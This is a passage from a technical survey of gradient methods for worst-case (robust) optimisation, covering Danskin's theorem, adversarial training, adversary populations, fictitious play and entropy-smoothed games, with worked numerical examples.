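The stronger belief comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a neural network misclassify it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) developed what became the standard defence. For each training image, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the pixels step by step in directions that raise the network's loss, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Training then updates the network's parameters θ with a gradient step that lowers the loss on the altered image. In game terms, θ is the agent's policy, the altered image is the adversary's strategy ν, and the loss is the cost J.

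To justify the gradient step, Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary from Danskin's theorem. Let ν* be a worst case for θ, and suppose that the gradient g = ∇J(θ, ν*) is not zero. According to the corollary, −g is then a descent direction for Φ, which means that any small enough step along −g lowers Φ. The proof puts d = g into Danskin's formula:

Φ′(θ; g) = max g · ∇J(θ, ν) ≥ g · g = ‖g‖² > 0.

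The inequality is correct, because ν* is one of the best responses in the maximum. But it shows that Φ rises along g, not that it falls along −g. For a differentiable function the two are equivalent, since the slope in one direction is minus the slope in the other. At a kink they are not, and a V rises both ways. Putting d = −g into the formula gives only

Φ′(θ; −g) = max −g · ∇J(θ, ν) ≥ −‖g‖².

This limits how fast Φ can fall but does not guarantee that it falls at all. The step lowers the cost against ν*, but it may raise the cost against another tied response.

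The corollary spread as an established fact. *TEAM* (2020), an attack-generation paper, cites Danskin's theorem as proof that the gradient at the inner maximum is a descent direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step against this gradient raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. Co-author Volkan Cevher teaches a one-dimensional version in his lecture slides, *Mathematics of Data* (2023), where the worst-case cost is |x|. A step from x = 0 against the gradient at one worst case raises this cost, as a similar step does at p = 1/2 in matching pennies.

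One could object that x = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction would have helped. A second parameter answers this.

### A step that always raises the cost

Suppose that a policy has two parameters, x and y, and that the adversary has two strategies, with costs 2x + y and −2x + y. Then

Φ(x, y) = max(2x + y, −2x + y) = 2|x| + y.

The graph consists of two planes that meet in a sloping valley along x = 0. At the origin both strategies have cost 0, and the gradients of their costs are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). The table shows the costs after a step of size η from the origin.

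| Step against | New point | First cost | Second cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (−2η, −η) | −5η | 3η | 3η |
| (−2, 1) | (2η, −η) | 3η | −5η | 3η |
| (0, 1) | (0, −η) | −η | −η | −η |

A step against either tied gradient raises Φ by 3η for any learning rate η > 0, so reducing the learning rate does not prevent the increase. A step against (0, 1), the average of the two gradients, lowers Φ by η.

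Let g be the gradient at one best response. By Danskin's formula, Φ falls at a positive rate along −g if and only if g has a positive inner product with the gradient at every best response. Here (2, 1) · (−2, 1) = −3, so the condition fails. In the earlier example with states A and B, the tied gradients have an inner product of about 0.4, so a step against either one lowers the cost. Cevher's slides guarantee descent only when the worst case is unique, which is stricter than necessary.

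The objection therefore matters little for tabular policies when the worst case is computed exactly over an (s, a)-rectangular set, where a projected gradient step never raises Φ. It applies when the adversary commits before seeing the agent's action, or when a neural network shares parameters between states.

### The shortest vector in the hull

The vector (0, 1) in the example is the shortest one in the convex hull of the tied gradients. Call this shortest vector g*. Every other vector g in the hull satisfies g · g* ≥ ‖g*‖², because otherwise moving slightly from g* towards g would give a shorter vector. Danskin's formula then gives

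Φ′(θ; −g*) ≤ −‖g*‖²,

so −g* is a descent direction whenever g* is not zero. It is also the steepest one. For any direction d of length 1, the slope of Φ is at least d · g*, which is never below −‖g*‖, and the direction of −g* attains this bound.

The weights determine whether a step against the mixture decreases Φ. If the first gradient gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the mixture is (4w − 2, 1), and a step against it changes Φ by (2|4w − 2| − 1)η. Φ falls by 0.2η at w = 0.6 but rises by η at w = 0.75. It decreases only when w is between 3/8 and 5/8.

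An algorithm can also use the length of g* to decide when to stop, because this length is 0 at an unconstrained minimum of Φ even if each best response on its own gives a non-zero gradient. The weights describe the mixed best response against which the agent has the least to gain from a small change to its policy.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, who applied it to text, describe the steps for each batch of training examples:

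1. Run the attack on every example from M different starting points, which gives M attacks per example.
2. Compute M gradients of the batch's average loss. The first uses the first attack on every example, the second uses the second attack, and so on.
3. Find the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the weighted average of the M gradients as short as possible.
4. Divide this average by its length and step against it.

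The third step is a small quadratic problem with M unknowns. Most of the computation is in the first two steps, which take M times as much work as ordinary adversarial training.

The tied set may be infinite, while the algorithm uses only M of its members. Latorre and colleagues give conditions under which such a sample still yields the steepest direction, but a small sample can miss a tie. In the two-plane example, two random attacks coincide with probability 1/2, and when they do, DDi takes the ordinary step that raises the cost. Suppose every example in a batch of 8 has two tied attacks and each run finds either with equal probability. With M = 3, all three runs on a given example find the same attack with probability 1/4, so the sample misses at least one tie in 90% of batches.

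Random starts do at least find different attacks. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on the same image, the final losses were tightly clustered, but the attacks lay far apart and at angles close to 90° to each other. DDi, however, depends on whether the gradients with respect to the network's parameters differ, which cannot be determined from the distances between attacks.

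The sampled losses are also never exactly equal, so the algorithm treats near-ties as ties, which can help near the valley. At the point (0.01, 0) of the two-plane example, the only best response has gradient (2, 1), and a step of size 0.1 against it raises Φ from 0.02 to 0.28 because it jumps across the valley. Counting the second strategy gives (0, 1), and a step of the same size lowers Φ to −0.08. Far from the valley, counting the second strategy can make the algorithm stop too early. In matching pennies at p = 0.6, an algorithm that counted tails as well as heads would get 0 as its shortest vector and stop, although the worst-case cost could still fall by 0.2.

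### Results on images and text

Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales signals using the average and spread of each batch), they found that DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training and made training more stable. They also report that PGD still does better with the common combination of batch normalisation and ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, and that they have no theoretical explanation for this. Cevher remarks in his slides that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

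The original experiments support that remark. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily throughout training, with sharper drops when they reduced the step size. Their larger CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, against 3.5% for the same network without adversarial training. One likely reason is that the loss is an average over many images, each with its own attacker. If two attacks tie on one image out of 100, the choice between them changes only a hundredth of the gradient, and the other 99 images usually determine whether the loss falls. A robust policy that faces a single adversary for a whole episode benefits less from this averaging.

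Raina, Cevher and colleagues tested DDi on language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, using attacks that replace words in the reviews. Under one of these attacks, an ordinary model kept 20.4% accuracy, a model trained with PGD kept 26.7%, and a model trained with DDi kept 61.1%. Most of DDi's apparent gain arose because the model assigned its chosen class a probability of almost 100% on nearly every input, which left the attack with no signal to follow. The researchers rescaled the model's outputs to sensible probabilities, searched for attacks on the rescaled model, and then tried those attacks on the original.

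| Training method | Accuracy under the first attack | Accuracy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with normalised gradients | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| PGD, with normalised gradients | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| DDi | 61.1% | 23.1% |

The overconfidence came from the last step of the algorithm, which divides the gradient by its length. Normalising gradients in ordinary training produced the same overconfidence, while DDi without normalisation did not. Averaging the tied attacks did not contribute to the apparent gain.

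A smaller benefit may remain. When Raina and colleagues increased the steps per attack in DDi training from 3 to 5, matching their PGD baseline, accuracy after rescaling rose to 31.1%, though results varied by several points between runs. Seven steps gave 31.2%. Using five attacks per example instead of three did not help, with accuracy of 28.1% at 5 steps and 29.9% at 7. In these tests, solving for each worst case more accurately helped more than collecting more of them.

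### The reply from the first view

Defenders of the single gradient can accept the counterexample but deny that it matters, because a subgradient step can move closer to the optimum without lowering Φ. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that one exact worst case is enough to obtain a subgradient. Replacing y with |y| gives the two-plane example a minimum at the origin, with Φ = 2|x| + |y|. From (0, 1), a step against the gradient (2, 1) with step size 0.1 leads to (−0.2, 0.9). Φ rises from 1 to 1.3, but the distance to the optimum falls from 1 to about 0.92.

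Repeated single-gradient steps also do the averaging required under the second view. In the original example, the first step from the origin leads to (−2η, −η), where Φ = 3η. The only best response there has gradient (−2, 1), so the next step leads to (0, −2η), where Φ = −2η. Two steps against the shortest vector (0, 1) lead to the same point. The two methods agree after any even number of steps. After any odd number, the single-gradient method is worse by 4η, a gap that goes to zero with the step size. The single-gradient method also needs only one attack per step, so with M = 3 it can take about three steps for each step of DDi.

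The reply is convincing about where training ends up, but less so about the policy at any given step. With a fixed step size, a designer who stops training after an odd step deploys the worse policy. Shrinking the steps removes the problem but slows training. Picking the best policy seen so far instead requires an accurate estimate of Φ for each candidate, which takes a lot of computation when the adversary is itself a learner.

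### Why minimising twice is different

The corollary would have been correct if the second player had been minimising too. *A Tale of Evil Twins*, for example, considers an attacker who alters both an input and the parameters of a neural network to lower the same loss. In reinforcement learning, a designer who chooses the shape of a robot along with its policy faces a similar problem. Let Ψ(θ) be the minimum of J(θ, ν) over ν, let ν* be any minimiser at θ, and let g be its gradient. For a small enough step η,

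Ψ(θ − ηg) ≤ J(θ − ηg, ν*) < J(θ, ν*) = Ψ(θ).

The step lowers the cost with ν* held fixed, and choosing a new ν can only lower it further. With a maximum in place of the minimum, the first inequality is reversed, because an adversary's new choice can only raise the cost. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from the version of Danskin's theorem for minima, by which the directional derivative along −g is at most −‖g‖².

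Averaging tied gradients can even do harm here. With the same two planes, Ψ(x, y) = min(2x + y, −2x + y) = y − 2|x|. From the origin, with step size η, a step against either gradient lowers Ψ by 5η, while a step against their average lowers it by only η, because the averaged step stays on the ridge at x = 0 and Ψ decreases to either side of it.

### Populations of adversaries

In reinforcement learning, the method closest to DDi is training against several learned opponents at once. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary pushes it with wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean into it and may fall when the wind stops or changes sides. The robot should instead prepare for a strong, steady wind from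 an unknown direction.

Standard adversaries in continuous control cannot represent such a wind, because they either pick one force in each state or draw it from a Gaussian distribution. If the distribution is narrow, the robot can cancel the force, and if it is wide, the pushes cancel each other on average. In a finite Markov game, a single policy can replace a mixture of tied strategies, but it must be free to choose any probabilities in each state. A Gaussian cannot, for example, put half its probability on a strong push north and half on a strong push south.

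Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), by Vinitsky and colleagues, trains n adversary networks with different random initial parameters. At the start of each episode it draws one of them at random, and that adversary adds its action, scaled by a strength factor, to the agent's action throughout the episode. The agent learns from every episode, and each adversary learns only from those in which it took part. Differences among the adversaries come from their initial parameters and from noise in the gradients, since no term in the objective rewards them for being different.

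In terms of cost, the agent minimises

max over ν₁, …, νₙ of [J(θ, ν₁) + … + J(θ, νₙ)] / n.

Each adversary appears in only one term, so the maximum is attained when every νᵢ is a best response, and it equals Φ(θ). Using a population of perfect adversaries therefore leaves the objective unchanged, but the gradient at a tie becomes an equally weighted average over whichever best responses the adversaries happen to find.

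Equal weights are cruder than the optimised weights of DDi. Suppose that five adversaries at the origin of the two-plane example each pick one of the two strategies at random. The equal average gives a descent direction only if they split three to two, which has probability 62.5%. Optimised weights give one whenever each strategy has at least one adversary, which has probability about 94%. A single adversary never gives a descent direction at this point. Adversaries in a real population do not choose at random, though. Vinitsky and colleagues expect that if the agent adapts too closely to one adversary, another will gain by attacking from elsewhere, which would push the population towards balance.

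They tested RAP on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half-cheetah". The agent may have a low cost in training only because the adversary is weak, so they instead chose settings on validation tasks with altered mass and friction. For the hopper, both varied from 0.7 to 1.3 times the normal value. For the other two, mass varied from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value and friction from 0.1 to 0.9 times. They then trained each method with ten random seeds and evaluated it on eight further tasks with altered dynamics.

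Policies trained against a single adversary were not consistently more robust, and new adversaries could easily exploit them. Training against a population of adversaries improved robustness on all three robots and did about as well as domain randomisation, in which the agent trains on a range of environments that a designer chooses by hand. This was a demanding comparison because domain randomisation used the same ranges of mass and friction as the validation tasks. These results do not show that ties caused the single adversary's failure, because a population also helps when one adversary has learned badly or the agent has learned to beat it in one particular way.

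Larger populations bring diminishing returns because each adversary trains on a smaller share of the episodes. With 10 adversaries, each gets about a tenth of the episodes, so its strategy may be far from a best response.

### Averaging over time

An alternative is to average over the past instead of running many opponents side by side. In fictitious play, a classical method from game theory, each player computes a best response to the average of its opponent's earlier strategies and then updates its own average:

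πₖ₊₁ = k/(k+1) · πₖ + 1/(k+1) · (best response to the opponent's average).

If the adversary's best responses in matching pennies alternate between heads and tails, their average approaches half heads and half tails, the only strategy that guarantees the adversary the value of the game. One weakness is that the guarantee holds only for the average, so the agent has to be able to play the average policy and not just the latest one.

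*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) uses fictitious play in racing and pursuit-like games with continuous actions. Its policies are diffusion models, which generate an action by removing random noise step by step. Such a policy can represent a choice between two very different actions, like the two wind directions, where a Gaussian would blur them together. The paper builds on a version of fictitious play that allows imperfect best responses as long as the errors and step sizes shrink to zero and the step sizes sum to infinity.

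In simulation, DiffFP converged up to 3 times faster than baselines based on standard reinforcement learning, and its success rate was on average 30 times higher. These figures reflect both averaging and a more flexible policy, so they do not measure how much the agent gains from facing several best responses. Karthikeyan and Pant also describe a problem that affects both averaging and populations. With a limited training budget, training stops before each new opponent is a true best response, and the weak opponents stay in the mixture.

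## Third view: change the game so that the best response is unique

Averaging over several best responses, in one gradient step or across a population of opponents, accepts the kinks in Φ as part of the problem. The third view removes them. It changes the game a little, usually by charging the adversary a penalty D(ν) for its choice of strategy, so that the adversary always has exactly one best response. With a penalty of strength τ > 0, the agent trains on

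Φ_τ(θ) = max over ν of [J(θ, ν) − τD(ν)].

Researchers call this regularisation. The agent now solves a slightly different problem, and most disagreement about this view is over how much the difference matters.

### How the penalty smooths the worst case

The penalty D has to be strongly convex, meaning that D − (μ/2)‖ν‖² is convex for some μ > 0. If J is also concave in ν, as it is when the adversary mixes over fixed strategies and J is linear in the mixture, then the adversary's objective J − τD is strongly concave. It cannot have two maximisers, because its value halfway between them would be higher. By Danskin's theorem, Φ_τ is differentiable everywhere, and its gradient is ∇J(θ, ν) at the single best response ν. The penalty does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient.

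A fixed step size also requires that this gradient not change too fast. Suppose that J(·, ν) is ℓ-smooth for every ν, and that a move by one player changes the other player's gradient by at most m times the distance moved. Let the policy move a distance δ.

1. The gradient of the adversary's objective changes by at most mδ, so the old best response may no longer be optimal.
2. Strong concavity makes that gradient change by at least τμ per unit of distance on the way to the new best response. The best response therefore moves by at most mδ/(τμ).
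3. The gradient of Φ_τ changes by at most ℓδ because the policy moved, and by at most m · mδ/(τμ) because the best response moved.

So Φ_τ is smooth with constant

ℓ + m²/(τμ).

The second term grows without limit as τ shrinks to 0, as it must if Φ itself has a kink.

### Matching pennies with an entropy penalty

The most common penalty is relative entropy, which measures how far a mixture is from a reference mixture. For an adversary who plays heads with probability q, the relative entropy from the uniform mix is

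D(q) = q ln(2q) + (1−q) ln(2(1−q)).

It is 0 at q = 1/2 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when the adversary always plays the same side. Maximising (2p − 1)(2q − 1) − τD(q) over q gives the odds of heads as

q / (1−q) = e^(2(2p−1)/τ).

Substituting this back in gives

Φ_τ(p) = τ ln cosh((2p−1)/τ),

where cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x). For τ = 0.1:

| p | Φ(p) | Φ_τ(p) | Adversary's probability of heads | Slope of Φ_τ |
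|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.88 | 1.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.98 | 1.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.431 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Far from the kink, the adversary plays almost as before, and Φ_τ is lower than Φ by nearly τ ln 2 ≈ 0.069, the largest possible error. Near p = 1/2 the adversary mixes, and the slope passes smoothly through zero, where the curvature is 4/τ = 40. The general formula gives the same value with ℓ = 0, m = 4 and μ = 4.

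With a step size of 1/40, an agent starting at p = 0.6 moves to 0.552, 0.513 and 0.5003. With the step size of 0.1 from the first section, it still oscillates, now between about 0.596 and 0.404. Smoothing therefore helps only if the agent's steps are short compared with the width of the rounded region.

The smoothed cost and the true cost usually have their minima at different policies, but in matching pennies the minima coincide because the game is symmetric. Suppose instead that a policy has one parameter x and the adversary has two strategies, with costs x and −3x. The worst-case cost is smallest at x = 0. The smoothed cost is smallest at x = (τ/4) ln 3, or 0.027 for τ = 0.1, where the true worst-case cost is also 0.027. With or without the penalty, the adversary plays the first strategy three quarters of the time at the optimum, because only that mixture gives the agent a zero gradient.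 With the penalty, the adversary chooses this mixture only if the first strategy has the higher cost, so the minimum moves to a positive x.

### Bias against curvature

If the penalty always lies between 0 and some number C, then Φ_τ is at most Φ and at least Φ − τC. Let θ_τ minimise Φ_τ and θ* minimise Φ. Then

Φ(θ_τ) ≤ Φ_τ(θ_τ) + τC ≤ Φ_τ(θ*) + τC ≤ Φ(θ*) + τC.

The agent loses at most τC by training on the modified objective instead of the original. Halving τ halves this bound but doubles the extra curvature, m²/(τμ), which halves the safe step size. For relative entropy from the uniform mix over n strategies, C is ln n, which is 6.9 for a thousand strategies and 13.8 for a million.

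Other penalties give a slightly different trade-off between error and curvature. The Moreau envelope, which appeared earlier only as a measure of progress in a proof, is itself a penalised game when the cost is convex. In matching pennies with λ = 0.05, it equals the worst-case cost when the adversary is penalised by 0.1(2q − 1)². Its largest error is 0.1 and its largest curvature is 20, so their product is 2, compared with 2.8 for the entropy penalty.

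Smoothing speeds up training when combined with an accelerated method, but not by itself. On a convex cost, plain gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to the curvature divided by the target error ε. With τ proportional to ε, this is of order 1/ε², the same as for subgradient steps on the original cost. Accelerated methods, which add momentum, take a number of steps proportional to the square root of that ratio, which is of order 1/ε. They rely on smoothness and have no such advantage when the cost has kinks.

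In a Markov game, J is not concave in the adversary's stationary policy. The usual remedy is to charge the penalty separately in every state, as in the bilevel method of Zheng and colleagues. For a fixed agent, the adversary's best achievable cost then satisfies

V(s) = τ ln [average over actions b of e^(Q(s, b)/τ)].

This equation has a single solution and determines a single policy, so the best response is again unique. But the penalty now applies at every step, and the bias can reach τ ln B / (1−γ) for B actions. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.69, so a penalty that looks negligible in one state may matter over a long horizon.

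### A soft maximum for robust MDPs

For contamination sets, where nature takes over with probability R at each step, the kinks come from the maximum over states in the equation for V. Wang and Zou replace it with the LogSumExp function

LSE(σ, V) = (1/σ) ln Σ e^(σV(s)),

where 1/σ plays the role of τ. The sum runs over all S states, and LSE exceeds the maximum by at most (ln S)/σ. Unlike the penalised cost above, it overestimates. The difference is only a constant, because the sum replaces an average, so the gradient and the best policy are the same under both conventions.

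Wang and Zou use LSE rather than an average of V with weights proportional to e^(σV(s)). With the average, the equation for V may no longer be a contraction, so repeated substitution might not converge. LSE is safer because if no entry of V changes by more than some amount, neither does LSE.

The smoothed gradient has the same form as the exact one, except that nature restarts the process at a random state, chosen with probability proportional to e^(σV(s)), instead of always at the costliest one. If nature chooses between two states with costs 0.5 and 0.4, it picks the worse one with probability 0.52 for σ = 1, 0.73 for σ = 10 and 0.99995 for σ = 100.

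With tabular policies, the smoothed cost still has gradient dominance, up to an extra error of

2γR ln S / (σ(1−γ)).

To bring the worst-case cost within 3ε of the optimum, Wang and Zou set σ so that the smoothing error equals ε. With γ = 0.9, R = 0.1, 12 states and ε = 0.1, σ is about 45. The method then takes on the order of 1/ε³ steps. An ordinary policy gradient takes on the order of 1/ε², and the extra factor of 1/ε arises because the curvature grows in proportion to σ. Halving ε therefore takes 8 times as many steps, compared with 16 times for the unsmoothed method of Wang, Ho and Petrik.

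These counts assume exact gradients. When the agent can only sample from the nominal kernel, it must also estimate worst-case costs, which it does by adding the LSE term to a standard learning rule. Wang and Zou bound the number of samples by order 1/ε⁷, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 128.

In experiments on randomly generated problems with 12 states and 6 actions, the policy did poorly at σ = 1, and the results approached those of the unsmoothed method as σ grew. This confirms that the approximation works but gives no sign that the smoothing helped in practice. For these sets, training on an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor avoids the kinks anyway, and mirror descent needs far fewer steps.

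### Uncertainty sets without corners

Nature's best response can also be unique without a penalty. The disc-shaped uncertainty set in the first view is one example, and any strongly convex set, whose boundary curves everywhere, behaves the same way. Li and colleagues prove that if the worst-case kernel is unique for every policy that gives all actions positive probability, then Φ is differentiable at all those policies.

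Uniqueness also fixes the stopping test from the first view, which can fail when the optimum lies on a kink. If the worst-case kernel is unique, an optimal policy satisfies the usual first-order condition against that kernel, so an algorithm can stop when the predicted gain is small.

Differentiability alone does not limit the curvature. For the Euclidean ball of radius β from the first view, the worst-case kernel moves by up to β/κ per unit change in V, where κ measures the spread of V across states. With β = 0.1, this rate is 0.07 for worst-case costs of 0, 1 and 2, but about 7 for costs of 1, 1.01 and 1.02, because a tiny change in the costs is then enough to change which states nature shifts probability toward.

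The kink returns at κ = 0, but κ can be 0 only if the policy has the same expected cost per step in every state. If one state always costs more than another, whatever the agent does, κ stays above some positive number and Φ is smooth, with no bias. The absence of bias assumes that the ball is the set the designer has in mind. If the designer starts with a triangle and rounds its corners, the game changes, and the bias is the difference between the two worst-case values.

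### False observations

Penalties are also useful when the adversary corrupts what the agent sees. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller crossing a valley by a short narrow bridge or a long wide one. In clear weather the short bridge is better, but in fog the wide one may be safer. A policy that only reacts smoothly to small observation errors would not discover this, because the wide bridge's advantage depends on what happens later.

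In the usual setup, the adversary can replace each sensor reading with any value within a fixed distance of the true one. Earlier methods trained the adversary as a second learner, alternating with the agent, which doubled the number of interactions with the environment. The agent also could not reuse old data, because each adversary learned from the behaviour of one particular agent.

Nakanishi and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty α · D(ν, p), where p is the uniform distribution over the permitted readings and D belongs to a family of divergences that includes relative entropy. With relative entropy, and leaving aside a separate entropy term in their objective, the adversary's best attack is to report each reading with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the expected cost if the agent acts on it. If there are three permitted readings with expected costs of 1,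 2 and 5, and α = 1, the adversary reports the last one 94% of the time and the penalised worst case is 3.97.

Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed agent policy, the adversary's value function is the negative of the agent's worst-case value function. The agent's value estimates therefore already give the adversary's best response, so the adversary needs no separate training. They build two algorithms on this result and report that both are robust and data-efficient.

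However, the bias bound τC does not carry over, because sensor readings are continuous and an adversary who always reports one exact value has infinite relative entropy from a uniform distribution. If the cost rises linearly from 0 to 1 across the permitted range, the penalised worst case at α = 0.1 is 0.77 rather than 1, because the adversary has to spread its reports over a range of values. Each further sensor of the same kind adds another 0.23 to the bias.

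### Linear-quadratic games

Some games already penalize the adversary's actions. In a linear-quadratic game, a standard model in control theory, the next state is a linear function of the current state x, the agent's control u and the adversary's disturbance w. The cost per step is quadratic in x and u, minus a quadratic penalty on w. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) studies the version without discounting, in which both players' actions are linear functions of the state.

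In one dimension, let the next state be x − u + w and the cost x² + u² − bw². If the agent plays u = 0.5x and the adversary plays w = kx, each step multiplies the state by 0.5 + k. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is

(1.25 − bk²) / (1 − (0.5 + k)²),

as long as 0.5 + k lies strictly between −1 and 1, so that the state dies away. For b = 10 the adversary has one best response, k ≈ 0.11, which raises the cost from 1.67 to 1.80.

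For b = 5 the formula simplifies to 5(0.5 + k)/(1.5 + k). This rises towards 2.5 as k approaches 0.5, but at k = 0.5 the state no longer decays to zero, so no permitted strategy attains the worst case. For smaller b, the cost grows without limit.

The standard form of Danskin's theorem does not apply here because the strategies that keep the system stable form an open set, which is not compact, and the set changes with the agent's policy. Bu and colleagues instead use a variant that Pierre Bernhard and Alain Rapaport published in 1995. It gives the gradient of the worst-case cost at every policy in an open region where the adversary's best response exists and is unique.

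The remaining task is to keep the agent inside that region. The region is hard to describe explicitly, so projecting back onto it after each step is impractical. Bu and colleagues let one player lead while the other computes an exact best response before every step. The leader uses the natural gradient, which leaves out the factor that measures how large the state tends to be in each direction, much as mirror descent leaves out d(s). They prove that if the steps are short enough, each of the leader's new policies still has a unique stabilising best response.

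The method converges to the equilibrium from any suitable starting point. It is slow at first, and then the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. A version that also uses curvature information squares the error at each step, up to a constant factor. With a constant of 1, an error of 0.1 would fall to 0.01 and then to 0.0001.

Either player can lead, but each choice needs its own condition at the equilibrium. These conditions ensure that the penalty on the adversary's disturbances is large enough to make its maximisation problem concave. The proofs also assume that a stabilising equilibrium exists, and none does when the penalty is too small.

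### When smoothing is not enough

Smoothness alone does not guarantee that an algorithm reaches an equilibrium. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) considers games with several players, each of whom wants the lowest long-run average cost under the kernel that is worst for that player. Even when two players have exactly opposed costs, the worst kernel usually differs between them. Their worst-case costs then no longer sum to zero, so the order in which they commit to policies can matter.

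Roch and Wang construct a game of this kind, with three states and two actions, that has no equilibrium in stationary policies. When a policy changes slightly, nature can switch the group of states in which the process ends up, so the long-run cost jumps. They prove that an equilibrium exists if every state is reachable from every other under all policies and kernels.

To search for it, they define a gap that sums, over players and states, how much worse each player's actions are than the best response. The gap is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium, but nature's choice of kernel makes it non-smooth. Their algorithm therefore descends a Moreau-smoothed version, updating its estimates of the players' costs faster than it updates the policies.

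An approximate equilibrium of the smoothed game with error ε is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with error of order λ + ε, where λ is the amount of smoothing. The algorithm provably converges to a stationary point of the smoothed gap, but gradient dominance generally fails, so that point need not be even an approximate equilibrium, however small λ is.

### What a softer adversary overlooks

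Critics of the third view object that the smoothed optimum protects the agent against a weaker opponent than the one it may meet. The bound τC makes this sound harmless, but it can be large compared with the costs that matter. Suppose that an adversary has a million strategies, of which all but one are harmless and the last costs the agent 1. With relative entropy from the uniform mix, the penalised worst case is

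τ ln [(999,999 + e^(1/τ)) / 1,000,000].

| τ | Penalised worst case | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 1 |

At τ = 0.1 the catastrophic attack has almost no effect on the objective. An agent optimizing this objective would not accept an extra loss of 0.003 against every strategy to eliminate the attack.

The simplest reply is to shrink τ during training. A large τ at the start lets the agent take long, stable steps, and each later stage begins close to its own optimum. But the safe step size shrinks in proportion to τ, so near a kink the agent eventually moves about as slowly as one that takes ever smaller subgradient steps. Another option is a reference mixture that puts more weight on dangerous strategies. If the catastrophic attack had a reference probability of 10%, the penalised worst case at τ = 0.1 would be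 0.77. This requires the designer to know in advance which attacks are dangerous.

### Whose robustness does regularisation provide?

Some defenders of the third view answer that regularisation is itself a form of robustness. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) prove a precise version of this claim in *Roping in Uncertainty*. They study games in which each player is unsure of its own payoffs and prepares for the worst values in an uncertainty set. Such a game has exactly the same equilibria as an ordinary game in which a penalty is subtracted from each player's payoff. The penalty is the largest loss that errors in the uncertainty set could cause, given the players' policies. The result extends from one-shot games to finite-horizon Markov games, state by state, when the uncertainty is s-rectangular.

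For example, suppose that errors in the costs of the agent's two actions form a vector of length at most α. An agent that plays the first action with probability p can lose an extra

α √(p² + (1−p)²),

which is α if it always plays the same action and 0.71α if it mixes equally. Preparing for such errors therefore pushes the agent towards mixing, as an entropy term does. McMahan and colleagues also translate entropy itself into an uncertainty set, but one that depends on the player's own policy. With relative entropy from the uniform mix over n actions, the worst case adds τ ln(nπ(a)) to the cost of action a, so it penalises the actions on which the player relies most.

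The equivalence helps with computation. Even in one-shot zero-sum games, solving a game with uncertain payoffs can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. McMahan and colleagues trace the difficulty to penalties that involve the product of the two players' policies. If the penalty splits into a separate strongly convex term for each player, the game can be solved in polynomial time.

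However, the equivalence does not answer the critics, because the penalty that smooths Φ is on the adversary rather than the agent. A penalty on the agent protects the agent against errors in its own costs. By the same theorem, a penalty on the adversary makes the adversary cautious about errors in its own payoffs, and this gives the agent no extra protection.

### Bounded rationality as the right model

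A stronger defence is that the softened opponent may be more realistic. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often but give every action some probability. With an entropy penalty, each player's response follows the exponential formula used throughout this section. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with risk aversion.

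Each player in their model minimises a risk-adjusted cost plus a penalty on its own policy. One standard choice for the risk-adjusted cost is

(1/r) ln E[e^(r · cost)],

where the expectation is over the opponents' actions and r > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. This formula is itself a penalised worst case. An imaginary adversary distorts the opponents' policies to harm the player, and pays 1/r times the relative entropy between the distorted and the actual policies. As r goes to 0 the player cares only about the average cost, and as r grows it prepares for the worst.

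Here the reference mixture is justified because it describes how the opponents actually play. The player gives less weight to attacks that are rare in the reference because its opponents seldom use them. In the example with a million strategies, the uniform reference had no such justification.

The main practical benefit is stability. Learned cost estimates always contain errors, and a Nash equilibrium can jump when the estimates change slightly. In the game εB from the section on changing games, an entropy penalty of strength 0.1 replaces the adversary's jump from bottom to top with a gradual change. The adversary plays top with probability 0.5 at ε = 0 and only 0.55 at ε = 0.01. Gonzales and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policies in their model change at most in proportion to the change in the estimated payoffs.

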